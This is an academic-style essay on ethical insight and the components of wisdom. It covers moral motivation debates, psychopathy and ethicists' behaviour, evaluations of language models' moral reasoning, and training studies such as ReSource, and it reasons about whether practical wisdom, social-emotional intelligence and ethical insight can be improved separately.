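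Murdoch took the word "attention" from the French philosopher Simone Weil and used it to mean "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways people fall short of it. They may not notice that anything calls for their attention, as happened to Ruth's colleagues. They may try to think about the other person but keep returning to their own grievances. Or they may keep their minds on the person but still see a fantasy. The encyclopedia objects that Murdoch mostly blames the individual ego for these failures and neglects stereotypes, which people absorb from their society without choosing to. M's class snobbery, for example, presumably came from her society.

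McDowell built a theory of virtue on similar ideas. He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and compares it to perception. Suppose a teacher knows that a boy will be crushed if he doesn't win the school prize, but a girl has earned it. A teacher sensitive only to feelings will wrongly give it to the boy. McDowell concludes that genuine kindness includes sensitivity to people's rights, and that all the virtues are really one complex sensitivity. As a description of ordinary people, his conclusion about the virtues is as hard to believe as Aristotle's claim that anyone with practical wisdom has all the other virtues.

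McDowell also denies that anyone could write this sensitivity down as a set of rules. He thinks that however subtle the code, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong. If he is right, no checklist can measure ethical insight completely, though a good one might still identify people who have very little.

### Whether seeing what is right must move us

Philosophers called internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated, at least a little, to do it. Externalists think that motivation depends on something further, such as a desire to be moral, which most people have and some may lack. The test case is the amoralist, who makes moral judgements but is completely indifferent to them. Internalists think no such person could exist.

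The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) sets out Michael Smith's argument for internalism, the view that being motivated is part of making a moral judgement. If a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic loses a long debate with a friend and comes to believe that abortion is permissible, we would expect her to stop protesting. When people change their moral judgements, their motivation reliably changes too, and internalists can explain this easily.

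Externalists can answer that most people want to do what is right, whatever it turns out to be. Smith objects that a good father cares about his children directly, and that caring only about doing "the right thing" would be a kind of fetish. This objection seems weak, because a person can have both desires, and one can lead to the other. A man may visit his aunt in hospital because he thinks he should, and then find that he wants her to get better.

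The main argument for externalism is that amoralists are easy to imagine. Internalists reply that these people don't really make moral judgements, but use moral words in "inverted commas", like a criminal who tells the judge that what he did was "wrong" because he hopes for a shorter sentence. This reply explains some other cases less well. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has worked for the sick and poor for twenty years. She still thinks she ought to continue, but she feels she has done enough and is no longer moved to. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists also mention people with depression. A depressed man may be certain that he should phone his lonely mother but feel no inclination to.

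Many internalists therefore make exceptions for depression and similar conditions. Some require only that a person's related judgements, such as the aid worker's earlier ones, came with motivation. With enough exceptions, internalism becomes hard to distinguish from externalism.

If externalists are right, ethical insight is separate from character. Julius King, in Murdoch's novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat*, perceives other people's vanity very accurately and uses it to hurt them. Murdoch would deny that he sees them justly, but an externalist could say that someone like him might see everything a good person sees and lack only the wish to act on it. If moderate internalism is right, insight and character are only partly separate. Ruth would have to feel some reluctance to join the talk at the table, but her fear of losing her job could outweigh it, so two people with equal insight could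 behave differently.

On McDowell's view, full ethical insight is the same thing as virtue, so nobody could gain one without the other. He thinks people who act badly can't see the situation exactly as a virtuous person would, because a contrary desire clouds their view. If Ruth keeps quiet in order to be popular, she doesn't fully appreciate the humiliation.

Like Aristotle's claim that wickedness blinds people, this is sometimes plausible. But if the only sign that Ruth's view is clouded is that she kept quiet, no evidence could ever count against McDowell. Internalism, even if true, also applies to false moral judgements. A father who sincerely believes that his daughter must marry the man he has chosen is strongly motivated by that belief, so motivation can't distinguish insight from mere conviction. It seems better to define ethical insight without reference to motivation, and then find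 out how often people who see what matters also act on it.

### Whether there is anything to see

Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody believes. If so, the staff were wronging Marta's father before Ruth arrived, and she recognised a fact. The philosopher J. L. Mackie disagreed. According to his "error theory", people making moral judgements are trying to describe objective values, and their judgements are all false because no such values exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares moral talk, on this view, to talk about unicorns. A scholar could be an expert on unicorns only in the sense of knowing the stories, and Ruth could similarly be an expert only on what people call humiliating.

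Mackie denied that objective values exist because he thought they would be very odd. Anyone who knew about one would have to be moved to pursue it, whatever they already wanted. But moral realists needn't accept this, and some, called externalists, think a person can know a moral fact without being moved to act on it.

Other anti-realists, known as non-cognitivists, think that moral judgements express attitudes and not beliefs. Their main argument combines internalism with David Hume's view of motivation:

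1. Anyone who sincerely judges an action right is motivated to some extent to do it.
2. Beliefs alone don't motivate anyone or produce anything that does.
3. Therefore moral judgements are not beliefs.

Externalists reject the first premise and McDowell rejects the second. So whether insight must motivate affects whether there is anything for it to be about.

Realists and anti-realists also disagree about how a person gets better at ethics. For a realist, M improves the way a doctor improves at diagnosis, by removing what distorted her view and getting closer to a truth that was already there. The difficulty is that a doctor can check her diagnosis against a blood test or an autopsy, whereas people can check a moral judgement only against other moral judgements.

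An anti-realist can say that M improves by standards she already holds. She disapproved of snobbery before she noticed her own, so dropping it makes her attitude to D more consistent with her other values. She is also better informed about D. A slave owner whose attitudes are well informed and perfectly consistent is a harder case. An anti-realist can condemn him wholeheartedly, but has more trouble than a realist explaining what he has failed to see. Smith takes a position in between. He thinks the right action is the one we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, so the slave owner is mistaken if full rationality would change what he wants.

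In practice, both accounts recommend much the same exercises, such as finding out more, imagining the other person's position and looking for bias in oneself. Much of what Ruth notices is the ordinary fact that a man can hear people discussing his body and is ashamed. Even Mackie could accept that some people are quicker than others to notice what humane people care about. If there are no moral facts, "ethical insight" can still refer to that ability, but we can no longer say that humane people are right and callous people are mistaken.

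### Moral reasoning scores and verbal ability

Psychologists have mostly measured moral reasoning, which is easier to test than moral perception. Their best-known questionnaire is the Defining Issues Test, which grew out of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral thinking develops in stages. In one of its stories, a man called Heinz considers stealing a drug that could save his dying wife. People read twelve questions someone might ask about the case, rate the importance of each, and rank the most important.

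Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, who developed the test, sort the questions by the kind of thinking behind them. Some concern personal interests, such as Heinz's love for his wife. Others concern maintaining norms, such as whether people should uphold the law. "Postconventional" questions appeal to ideals for organizing society that people can share and criticize. For each story, a person's top four choices earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the main score is the share of points that go to postconventional questions. Someone who ranks postconventional questions first and third gets 6 of the 10 points for that story, or 60%.

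Sanders et al. (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability*, gave the test to two groups of adolescents in the top 0.5% for intellectual ability. The adolescents scored much like people with more education, and higher than college freshmen four to five years older. The researchers attributed this to the adolescents' superior verbal ability and found no evidence that the test measures anything distinct from it.

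Stephen Thoma and colleagues replied in 1999. They reviewed the research and concluded that the test provides information that neither verbal ability nor political attitudes can explain, according to *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning* (Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues, 2019). The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because verbal ability could explain why gifted teenagers outscore older students even if something else explains many of the differences in score between people with similar vocabularies.

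Corcoran and colleagues also combined 18 studies with 6,992 participants and found a small positive relationship between moral reasoning and academic ability (an effect size of 0.24). We would expect a much closer relationship if the moral reasoning test only measured vocabulary. The comparison isn't exact, because academic ability included school and college grades, which also depend on effort. Results vary between studies. One found that scores on matrix puzzles didn't predict moral reasoning, and another found no reliable link between moral reasoning and verbal ability.

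Gifted teenagers also differ from other people in more than verbal ability. *Moral Judgment Developmental Differences between Gifted Youth and College Students* (Derryberry, Wilson and Snyder, 2005) compared 97 gifted young people with 140 college students. The gifted group did better on aspects of moral judgement, but they also differed in personality and gave more complex explanations of other people's behaviour.

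Whichever side is right about verbal ability, the test measures ethical insight only indirectly. It gives people the twelve questions, whereas Ruth's whole achievement was to notice something without being prompted. It also favours a particular style of thought. Rest and colleagues' definition of postconventional thinking includes nearly all modern moral philosophers but excludes people who base moral duty on God's will, so a nun who shelters refugees because she believes God commands it might score low. The research on verbal ability is therefore evidence about skill in moral reasoning, and we should be cautious about extending it to insight.

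### People who judge well and behave badly

Psychopathic offenders might be real amoralists. If they know right from wrong as well as other people do but don't care, then a person can make a moral judgement without being motivated to act on it.

One influential study suggested that psychopaths don't know right from wrong. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* recounts that James Blair tested psychiatric patients with a legal classification of psychopathic disorder and found that they struggled to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Most people think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with permission.

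Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) reached the opposite conclusion in *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*. They gave 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people moral dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. All three groups showed the same pattern of judgements, considering harm by physical contact, such as pushing a man to his death, less permissible than harm done in more remote ways. But with only 14 psychopathic offenders, the study would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation between them and healthy people about two times in three.

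Other researchers disagree with them. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists several studies that found no effect of psychopathy on responses to such dilemmas, and several in which people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person for many. Its own study found that the traits affect what people would choose to do but not what they judge to be right, as an externalist would predict.

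The dilemmas may also be the wrong test. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that people can answer them by applying abstract principles, without responding to anyone's distress. The study asked members of the public separately about frightening people and physically hurting them, and found that psychopathic traits did affect judgements about causing emotional distress. So people with these traits may know the general rule against harm and still fail to see why a particular threat is cruel.

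Intelligence may help psychopaths hide a lack of ethical insight. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses a study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, who asked offenders to sort wrongs into moral and conventional ones and told them that exactly half belonged in each group. Psychopathy as a whole didn't predict worse performance, though its emotional component did. Intelligence explained 54% of the variance in performance. *Psychopaths and blame* suggests that intelligent people can learn how others use moral language, which would let them sort the wrongs correctly without making the moral judgement themselves.

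*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of American online workers that tried to separate ethical insight from knowledge of accepted rules. It asked some participants whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. Psychopathic traits seemed to affect the answers partly through participants' understanding of society's standards and partly through their own standards. Overall, the evidence suggests that many people with psychopathic traits know most moral rules but care less about them, and probably fail to see some of what the rules protect. It doesn't establish that anyone has full ethical insight and no concern for others.

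According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adina Roskies argues that people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, an area at the front of the brain, are counterexamples to internalism. They do well on intelligence tests and make normal moral judgements, but they often don't act on those judgements, and they lack the usual skin response to emotional pictures. Critics reply that these people may have some motivation after all, or may use moral words only to report what others consider right or wrong. Many of them also learned about right and wrong before the injury, so they may be repeating judgements that used to move them. If so, their cases show that people can keep moral knowledge after they stop caring, but not that they could acquire it without ever caring.

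For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked about voting, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with one's mother and several other matters. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of them.

The ethicists held stricter opinions on eating meat than the other professors did, but the groups differed less in what they reported eating. Sixty percent of the ethicists, 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the remaining professors said that regularly eating mammals such as cows and pigs was morally bad. When asked about their last evening meal, 37%, 33% and 45% respectively said that it had included such meat. These figures rely on honest answers, but the researchers also observed some behaviour directly.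 They sent the professors emails that seemed to come from students, and the ethicists answered 62% of them, the other philosophers 59% and the remaining professors 58%.

These results are good evidence that skill in moral argument does little to improve everyday conduct, at least among professors. They are weaker evidence about ethical insight, because a person can become a professor of ethics without being especially quick to notice that a student is in trouble. Moderate internalists can also accept the results, since the ethicists may feel some reluctance when they eat meat.

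### Language models' moral judgement

Language models are trained on more moral argument than any professor has read, and many people like the advice they give. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

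In an earlier study by Aharoni and colleagues, described in The Psychologist, 286 people compared ten pairs of moral evaluations, each with one written by a person and one by an AI model. They tended to rate the AI's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. University students wrote the human evaluations, which made this an easier test for the AI. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the models' advantage to their style.

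Ratings like these show what people find persuasive. If most of the care home's staff see nothing wrong at mealtimes, they may well prefer an adviser who also sees nothing wrong and writes pleasantly about dignity. *Position* (2026), a review, makes a related criticism of tests without human raters. Most check whether a model's answers match the values people report, and few check whether it can apply moral principles correctly to a particular case.

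Some newer tests score the reasoning. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes MoReBench, which has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by experts. The researchers who built it found that larger models didn't predictably reason better, and that models favoured particular moral theories. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same data. In that study, models wrote criteria for judging an answer, as the experts had, and these matched the experts' criteria better than the models' ordinary answers had.

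When asked for criteria, the models could list more of the relevant considerations than they had mentioned when they answered the dilemmas. Perhaps they can identify what matters but fail to use it. The low scores may also partly reflect a sensible choice about what to leave out, since a good adviser wouldn't raise 23 points with someone in distress. And a request for criteria, like the list in the Defining Issues Test, reveals that there are moral considerations to find.

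*Discerning What Matters* (2025), by Daniel Kilov and colleagues, tested whether models could find the morally important facts without so much help. On standard dilemmas, where those facts are prominent, six leading models generally did better than people without training in ethics. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that buried the important facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than untrained people. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The design is still the most useful of those described here because it comes closest to what Ruth did.

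Good answers alone can't settle whether a model has ethical insight. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains what Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable underlying commitments. A pupil who has memorized a proof can write the same exam answer as one who understands it, so teachers tell them apart by changing the problem. Researchers can similarly check whether a model's judgement stays the same when they reword a dilemma and changes when they alter a fact that matters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a further difficulty, that a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints. The care home's ethics adviser can also do this, and it is a sign of skill in argument.

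Passing such tests would not show that a model cares about anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* states that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation and concern for others. McDowell would presumably agree, since he holds that full insight and virtue are the same. An externalist could credit a model with insight and leave open whether it cares. The best evidence of insight would come from what the model notices during other work. Suppose a care home's manager asks an AI agent to find the cheapest staffing plan, and the agent points out without prompting that nobody would be there to wash the residents at weekends. It has then picked out something that matters in a task that nobody presented as a moral problem.

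## Whether the three capacities can be improved one at a time

An AI agent might notice that nobody would be there to wash the residents, yet not know what to do about it or how to tell the manager without offending her. Ethical insight, practical wisdom and social-emotional intelligence therefore look like different abilities. But they could still improve only together, as a child's left and right legs grow together. To find out whether teachers or AI developers can improve one without changing the others, we need to look at the results of attempts to do so.

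### Why divide wisdom at all

Suppose a village headman sells the common land, and everyone later agrees that this was unwise. He may have signed in a hurry and missed the clause about water. He may have read every clause but failed to notice that the herders felt cheated. Or he may have understood both the contract and the herders, but never considered what he owed the families who had nowhere else to graze their goats. Telling him to be wiser wouldn't help with any of these mistakes. A habit of waiting a week before signing would help with the first, but it wouldn't help him tell when people are angry.

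Dividing wisdom also lets researchers start work before they agree on what wisdom is. Doctors have no agreed definition of health, but they can still test a patient's lungs and treat them. Similarly, people who disagree about whether Whitcomb's depressed sage is wise could still agree on how well he reads faces.

Leong, an enthusiast for wisdom, remarks in a note that "wisdom is a cluster of different things", and expects that a wisdom explosion would need a system that is fairly strong in several subtypes. This supports dividing wisdom, but it also suggests that improving one part wouldn't be enough for such an explosion. Leong doesn't list the subtypes, so we can't tell whether they match the three capacities.

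Walsh (2015), in *What Is Wisdom?*, separates practical wisdom from three kinds of insight into life: intuitive, like that of a grandmother with little schooling; conceptual, like that of a philosopher; and "transconceptual", a direct grasp of reality that contemplative traditions say they can teach. He thinks that different kinds of training may foster different kinds of wisdom. Some of his evidence is that yoga students follow a fixed sequence: they listen to teachings, reflect on them, meditate on them and then enter a state of unbroken concentration. This shows that experienced teachers believe the kinds are distinct, but not that the exercises work as intended. Walsh says there is "painfully little" experimental evidence that any such practice makes people wiser, and proposes comparing different kinds of meditation on different measures of wisdom.

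### How psychologists have divided it

Monika Ardelt's model of wisdom, one of the best known, underlies the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) describes the model's dimensions as a desire to know the truth about life, a willingness to look at things from different perspectives, and compassionate love for others. The group behind the San Diego Wisdom Scale started with six components and later added spirituality as a seventh (UC San Diego Health, 2020).

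In *What is Wisdom and Can it be Taught?*, Kallio and Tynjälä compared 15 models of wisdom and four attempts to combine earlier models. From these they built the Holistic Wisdom Model, which has cognitive, affective-social, ethical-existential and action dimensions. They object to making spirituality a component because the word is vague and some atheists reject it, and they prefer to talk about a person's philosophy of life.

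The table compares these divisions with the three capacities. The matches are rough.

| Division | Practical wisdom | Social-emotional intelligence | Ethical insight | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ardelt | Desire to understand life, looking from several perspectives | None | None | Compassionate love |
| San Diego group | Decisiveness, self-reflection, accepting other views, social decision-making | Managing emotions, empathy | Sense of fairness, in part | Compassion, altruism, spirituality |
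| Holistic Wisdom Model | Deep insight, combining perspectives | Managing emotions, empathy | Ethical principles, in part | Compassion, acting for the common good |

None of these models clearly includes ethical insight. They include caring about what is right, or being committed to it, but someone can have that commitment without the insight. The care-home worker who gave her unpaid evenings to the residents was committed, and she still joined in the talk about bowels. All three models also include concern for others, which isn't one of the three capacities. Someone could therefore improve in all three capacities and remain as selfish as before, unless their concern for others also grew.

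Researchers also disagree about how many parts wisdom has. Kallio and Tynjälä report that some consider one component necessary, and others two, three, six or seven. This disagreement doesn't rule out dividing wisdom, since the same thing can be validly divided in several ways. But it does mean that the divisions come mostly from sorting descriptions of wise people, and the resulting categories may not correspond to abilities that change separately.

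### A test for separate capacities

A company that runs many care homes could test whether the three capacities can be improved separately by assigning carers at random to one of three courses, or to none. One course would teach them to make difficult decisions, one to read and calm emotions, and one to notice what matters morally. All the carers would take a test of each capacity before and after the courses. If the capacities are separable, each course should raise scores for the capacity it teaches and leave the other two scores unchanged.

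The results below are invented. Each number is the improvement over carers who took no course, in standard deviations. An improvement of 0.5 would move an average carer above about 69% of untrained carers.

If the capacities are separable, the results might look like this:

| Course | Judgement test | Social-emotional test | Ethical insight test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
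| Emotions | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Ethics | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If they are inseparable, the results might look like this:

| Course | Judgement test | Social-emotional test | Ethical insight test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Emotions | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Ethics | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the separable case, each course raises scores on the ability it teaches by 0.5 on average and scores on the other abilities by 0.05. In the inseparable case, the averages are 0.4 and 0.35. A researcher who tested each group only on the ability it had studied would see a gain of 0.5 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, and couldn't tell the cases apart. To distinguish them, the researcher would also have to test each group on the abilities it hadn't studied.

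Small studies can easily make abilities look more separate than they are. With 80 carers in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about

1.96 × √(2/80) ≈ 0.31.

The company could therefore measure no improvement when the real improvement was 0.3. To cut the margin to 0.1, it would need about 770 carers per group, or fewer if it used their earlier scores to reduce the noise.

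Results are also harder to interpret when a course improves an ability it wasn't meant to teach. If the emotions course improves ethical insight, the two abilities may be linked, or the teacher may have talked a lot about fairness. But if even one well-designed course raises social-emotional intelligence and a large study finds no change in the other abilities, we know that social-emotional intelligence can grow without them. Training one ability may also improve another without the reverse being true. For example, learning to read people might improve carers' judgement, while practice in making decisions might not help them read people.

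### Training attention, compassion and perspective-taking

The closest thing to this test is the ReSource project, a nine-month study of mental training in Germany. Trautwein, Kanske and colleagues (2020), in *Differential benefits of mental training types*, report results from 332 healthy adults aged 20 to 55. The project had three courses, each lasting three months:

- Presence trained attention. People practised focusing on their breathing and on one part of the body after another.
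- Affect trained compassion. People practised wishing themselves and others well, and told a partner each day about something difficult and something they were grateful for.
- Perspective trained understanding of one's own and other people's minds. People practised watching their thoughts come and go. They also described an event from the day as one side of their personality would have experienced it, and a partner had to work out which side was speaking.

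Each course began with a three-day retreat, followed by weekly two-hour sessions and daily practice at home. Two groups of about 80 people took Presence first and then the other courses in opposite orders. A third group took only Affect, and 90 people took the tests without any training. The review *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* explains that the opposite orders let each group serve as a comparison for the other. This matters because people on any demanding course may improve through enthusiasm alone, and comparing them only with untrained people would hide that.

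The researchers measured attention by having people press a button to show which way an arrow pointed while other arrows distracted them. They measured compassion and understanding with short videos of people talking about their lives. Viewers rated how much compassion they felt for the speaker and answered multiple-choice questions about what the speaker was thinking.

The table gives improvements over the untrained group in standard deviations. We can work out the compassion figures from the published comparisons by averaging over the periods in which people took each course.

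| Course | Fewer errors on the attention task | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Affect | 0.40 if taken first, no reliable gain later | 0.34 |
| Perspective | No reliable gain | 0.25 |

Presence reduced errors without making people more compassionate (the −0.17 could be due to chance). This is evidence against the idea that learning to pay attention is enough to make people more compassionate. But Affect reduced errors almost as much when people took it first, so the gain in attention wasn't specific to attention training. People who took Affect first also became slower than the untrained group, and may have traded some speed for accuracy. Presence had no reliable effect on the researchers' main measure, which combined speed and errors.

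Affect raised compassion more than either of the other courses did, as it should if the capacities are separable. But Perspective, the course in understanding minds, also raised compassion, though it wasn't meant to. In the two periods when some people were taking Affect and others Perspective, compassion rose by about 0.45 with Affect and 0.25 with Perspective. The effect of Affect also varied widely between groups. Its advantage over no training was 0.68 for people who took it straight after Presence, but only 0.13 for those who took it alone and 0.22 for those who took it last, and neither of these smaller gains was reliable. Presence, which trains attention, may prepare people to benefit from compassion training, but that wouldn't explain why the group who took Affect last, after both other courses, gained so little.

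Trautwein and colleagues report that people's understanding of what others think "partially improved" after the Perspective course. *Investigating differential effects of socio-emotional and mindfulness-based online interventions on mental health*, the protocol for a later study, calls the course "unrivaled" at this, which sounds stronger than the original result. Still, this is in one way better evidence than the compassion ratings, because the multiple-choice questions have correct answers, while someone rating their compassion after three months of practising kindness knows what they are supposed to feel.

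ReSource is good evidence that compassion, understanding what others think, and attention respond differently to training, but it is only indirect evidence about the three capacities. Understanding what others think is part of social-emotional intelligence, but compassion is a form of concern for others, and attention is a general mental ability that helps with nearly everything. These results don't measure practical wisdom or ethical insight.

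### Trials on one component at a time

Many smaller trials have tried to improve a single component of wisdom. In *Outcomes of Randomized Clinical Trials* (2020), Lee and colleagues looked for such trials that had at least 40 participants and measured the component with a published test. NEJM Journal Watch reports that they combined 57 trials with 7,096 adults and children, some healthy and others with psychiatric or medical conditions. The trials targeted prosocial behaviour (such as empathy and altruism), emotional regulation or spirituality. Almost half significantly improved the component they targeted, and no component was easier to improve than the others.

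These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to teach emotional regulation, but they don't show that it is separable, because the analysis covered only the component that each trial targeted. In the invented tables, they would fill only the diagonal. The results would look the same even if learning to control anger also made people more generous.

Trials that try to improve wisdom as a whole have a similar gap. Chow and Fung (2021), in *Narrative Group Intervention to Rediscover Life Wisdom*, studied 157 older people in Hong Kong. They assigned 75 to four two-hour group sessions, where they told their life stories using the image of a tree, and the rest to a waiting list. Those in the sessions rated themselves as wiser over time, and the effect lasted through the follow-ups. But they knew the treatment was meant to bring out their wisdom, and we can't tell from a single self-rated score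 which part of wisdom changed.

*Wisdom psychotherapy in adjustment disorders* (Linden, 2025) used a stronger comparison. Patients who were struggling to cope with a bad experience received either group therapy designed to teach wisdom or an established group therapy that encourages people to be more active. Scores on a wisdom scale rose by 5.3 points with wisdom therapy, 0.4 with the other therapy and 0.2 in a matched group who received ordinary care. Linden describes the difference as statistically significant, but the printed p-value is 0.13, well above the usual limit of 0.05, so either the number is a misprint or the description is wrong.

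Teachers have even less evidence to guide them. Kallio and Tynjälä started with about 310 publications on wisdom and found only six that tested whether teaching in schools or universities could develop it.

### Training judgement

The training most relevant to practical wisdom asks people to step back from their own problems. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* describes an experiment in which Ethan Kross and Igor Grossmann asked Americans with strong political views to imagine that a candidate they opposed would become president. Half thought about this as Americans living in the United States, and half as Icelanders living in Iceland. Those who imagined being Icelanders were humbler about what they knew and more willing to join a discussion with people from the other party.

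In 2021 Grossmann's group tested whether such effects could last beyond a single sitting, in two preregistered experiments with a total of 555 people. In the first, Canadian adults kept a diary for a month about the most important event of each day, writing about themselves either as "I" or in the third person. Those who wrote in the third person reasoned more wisely about conflicts afterwards than they had before. In the second experiment, which lasted a week, third-person writers showed the same advantage over people who wrote "I" and over people given no instructions about pronouns.

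The diary experiments are good evidence that a simple exercise can improve one kind of judgement. But the researchers' definition of wise reasoning includes considering other people's viewpoints, so the experiments can't distinguish better judgement from better understanding of others. It is also unclear whether the diaries gave people a new ability or reminded them to use one they already had. Grossmann's earlier review, *Wisdom and How to Cultivate It*, stresses that the same person thinks much more wisely in some situations than in others, which suggests that reminders could help a lot. Glück and Weststrate similarly say that short exercises of this kind activate knowledge and skills that people already have.

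In another experiment that Glück and Weststrate describe, researchers got people thinking about what wise people are like, for instance by sorting cards, and then told them to answer Berlin test problems as wisely as they could. On average, this made no difference. People high in intelligence, life experience, and openness and self-regulation did better than under the usual instructions, but people low in them did worse. The effect of an exercise can therefore depend on abilities it doesn't train, and this may not show up in the average result.

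### Teaching ethics

In 2020, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether an ordinary ethics lesson changes what students do. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

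Among those who had studied meat, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%. Among those who had studied charity, it was 52% before and after. In a questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also gave out food vouchers to measure students' choices, but few students used them, and the researchers detected no effect in the voucher data.

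The two lessons served as controls for each other, and the receipts don't rely on students to report their purchases honestly. The result is surprising because professors of ethics behave no better than their colleagues on most matters. One difference is that the professors had thought about ethics for years, while some of the students may have been considering the ethics of eating meat for the first time.

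In a follow-up, the same philosophers compared receipts from 113 students who had the lesson on meat with receipts from 226 who didn't. Those who had the lesson bought less meat afterwards, while the others bought about as much as before. Half of those who had the lesson also saw a film with footage from factory farms, but the film made no detectable difference to their opinions.

The students probably did not gain ethical insight in general. Their teachers told them that eating meat raises a moral question and gave them arguments about it. To find out whether the students had become better at noticing moral questions, the researchers would have to see whether they later spotted one that nobody had mentioned, as Ruth did at the care home. The researchers would also have to test the students' judgement and social-emotional intelligence to know whether the lesson left these unchanged. So nobody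 has yet used training studies to fill in the table for the three capacities.

### The unity of the virtues

Many philosophers would expect any attempt to improve the three capacities one at a time to fail. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that courage, justice and the other virtues are all one thing, knowledge of good and bad. Aristotle thought the virtues were distinct, but that each requires practical wisdom and practical wisdom brings them all. If he is right, nobody can fully acquire one virtue before the others.

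The argument has some force even for people who can't believe that conclusion. A manager who is kind but has no sense of justice will keep giving the best shifts to whoever cries in her office. Her kindness itself seems incomplete, because what she does isn't kind to the others. Similarly, Ruth could see that the mealtime talk was humiliating only because she could tell that a silent man was ashamed. Someone who could never tell what others feel would miss much of what matters morally, even after a good ethics course.

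Modern versions are weaker. Neera Badhwar argues that the virtues go together within an area of life but not across areas, so a man might be brave, fair and kind at work and none of these at home. Gary Watson suggests only that a person with one virtue must be alert to the considerations behind the others. A manager who is kind needn't be perfectly just, but she has to notice when fairness is at stake.

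The care-home company could test Badhwar's version. If she is right, a course for carers might improve all three capacities on tests about residents but none of them on tests about the carers' own families. Improvement would then spread between capacities but not between areas of life, and the company would do better to teach people about particular situations than to teach each capacity separately.

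The weaker versions don't rule out training one capacity at a time. They imply at most that each capacity requires the others to some degree, and one quality can change while another that it requires stays the same. Ruth's colleagues may already read faces well enough to see what she saw. If so, an ethics course could improve their insight without making them any better at reading faces.

### Needing every part at the same moment

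Glück and Weststrate make a different objection. Their "elephant model", named after the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and disagree about the whole, explains how people come to behave wisely when it is hardest. It works in three steps:

1. A difficult and upsetting situation puts a person in some state of mind. People who are curious, concerned for others and good at managing their emotions are more likely to stay open, caring and calm.
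2. That state of mind determines how much of their knowledge of life, their awareness of its limits and their ability to examine their own thinking they can use.
3. What they can use determines how wisely they behave.

One example is an excellent psychotherapist whose own life is in disarray. The therapist stays calm with clients and can use everything they know, but is too angry to use it in a quarrel at home.

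Glück and Weststrate give no formula, but multiplication can illustrate their idea. Suppose the therapist scores 0.9 out of 1 for knowledge, and their combined score for openness and calm is 0.9 at work and 0.3 at home. Their behaviour then scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at work and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 at home. Raising their knowledge to 1.0 would raise the behaviour score at home only to 0.30. Raising their combined openness and calm at home by the same amount, to 0.4, would raise it to 0.36, a gain three times as large.

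So the model implies that training one part may achieve very little if another part is holding the person back. This is compatible with training the parts separately, and it gives a reason to find the weakest part and work on that, as supporters of dividing wisdom recommend.

Glück and Weststrate's evidence that the components of wisdom belong together is suggestive. Scores on different wisdom tests correlate only weakly. But when raters scored people's stories about hard times in their lives, using criteria from four models of wisdom, the ratings correlated at 0.70 to 0.80. Glück and Weststrate conclude that the components come together when people face real difficulties. The ratings may instead agree because a thoughtful, well-told story impresses raters whatever criteria they use. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could ask three friends of each person how that person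 handled the same crisis, with one friend rating calm, another concern and the third judgement.

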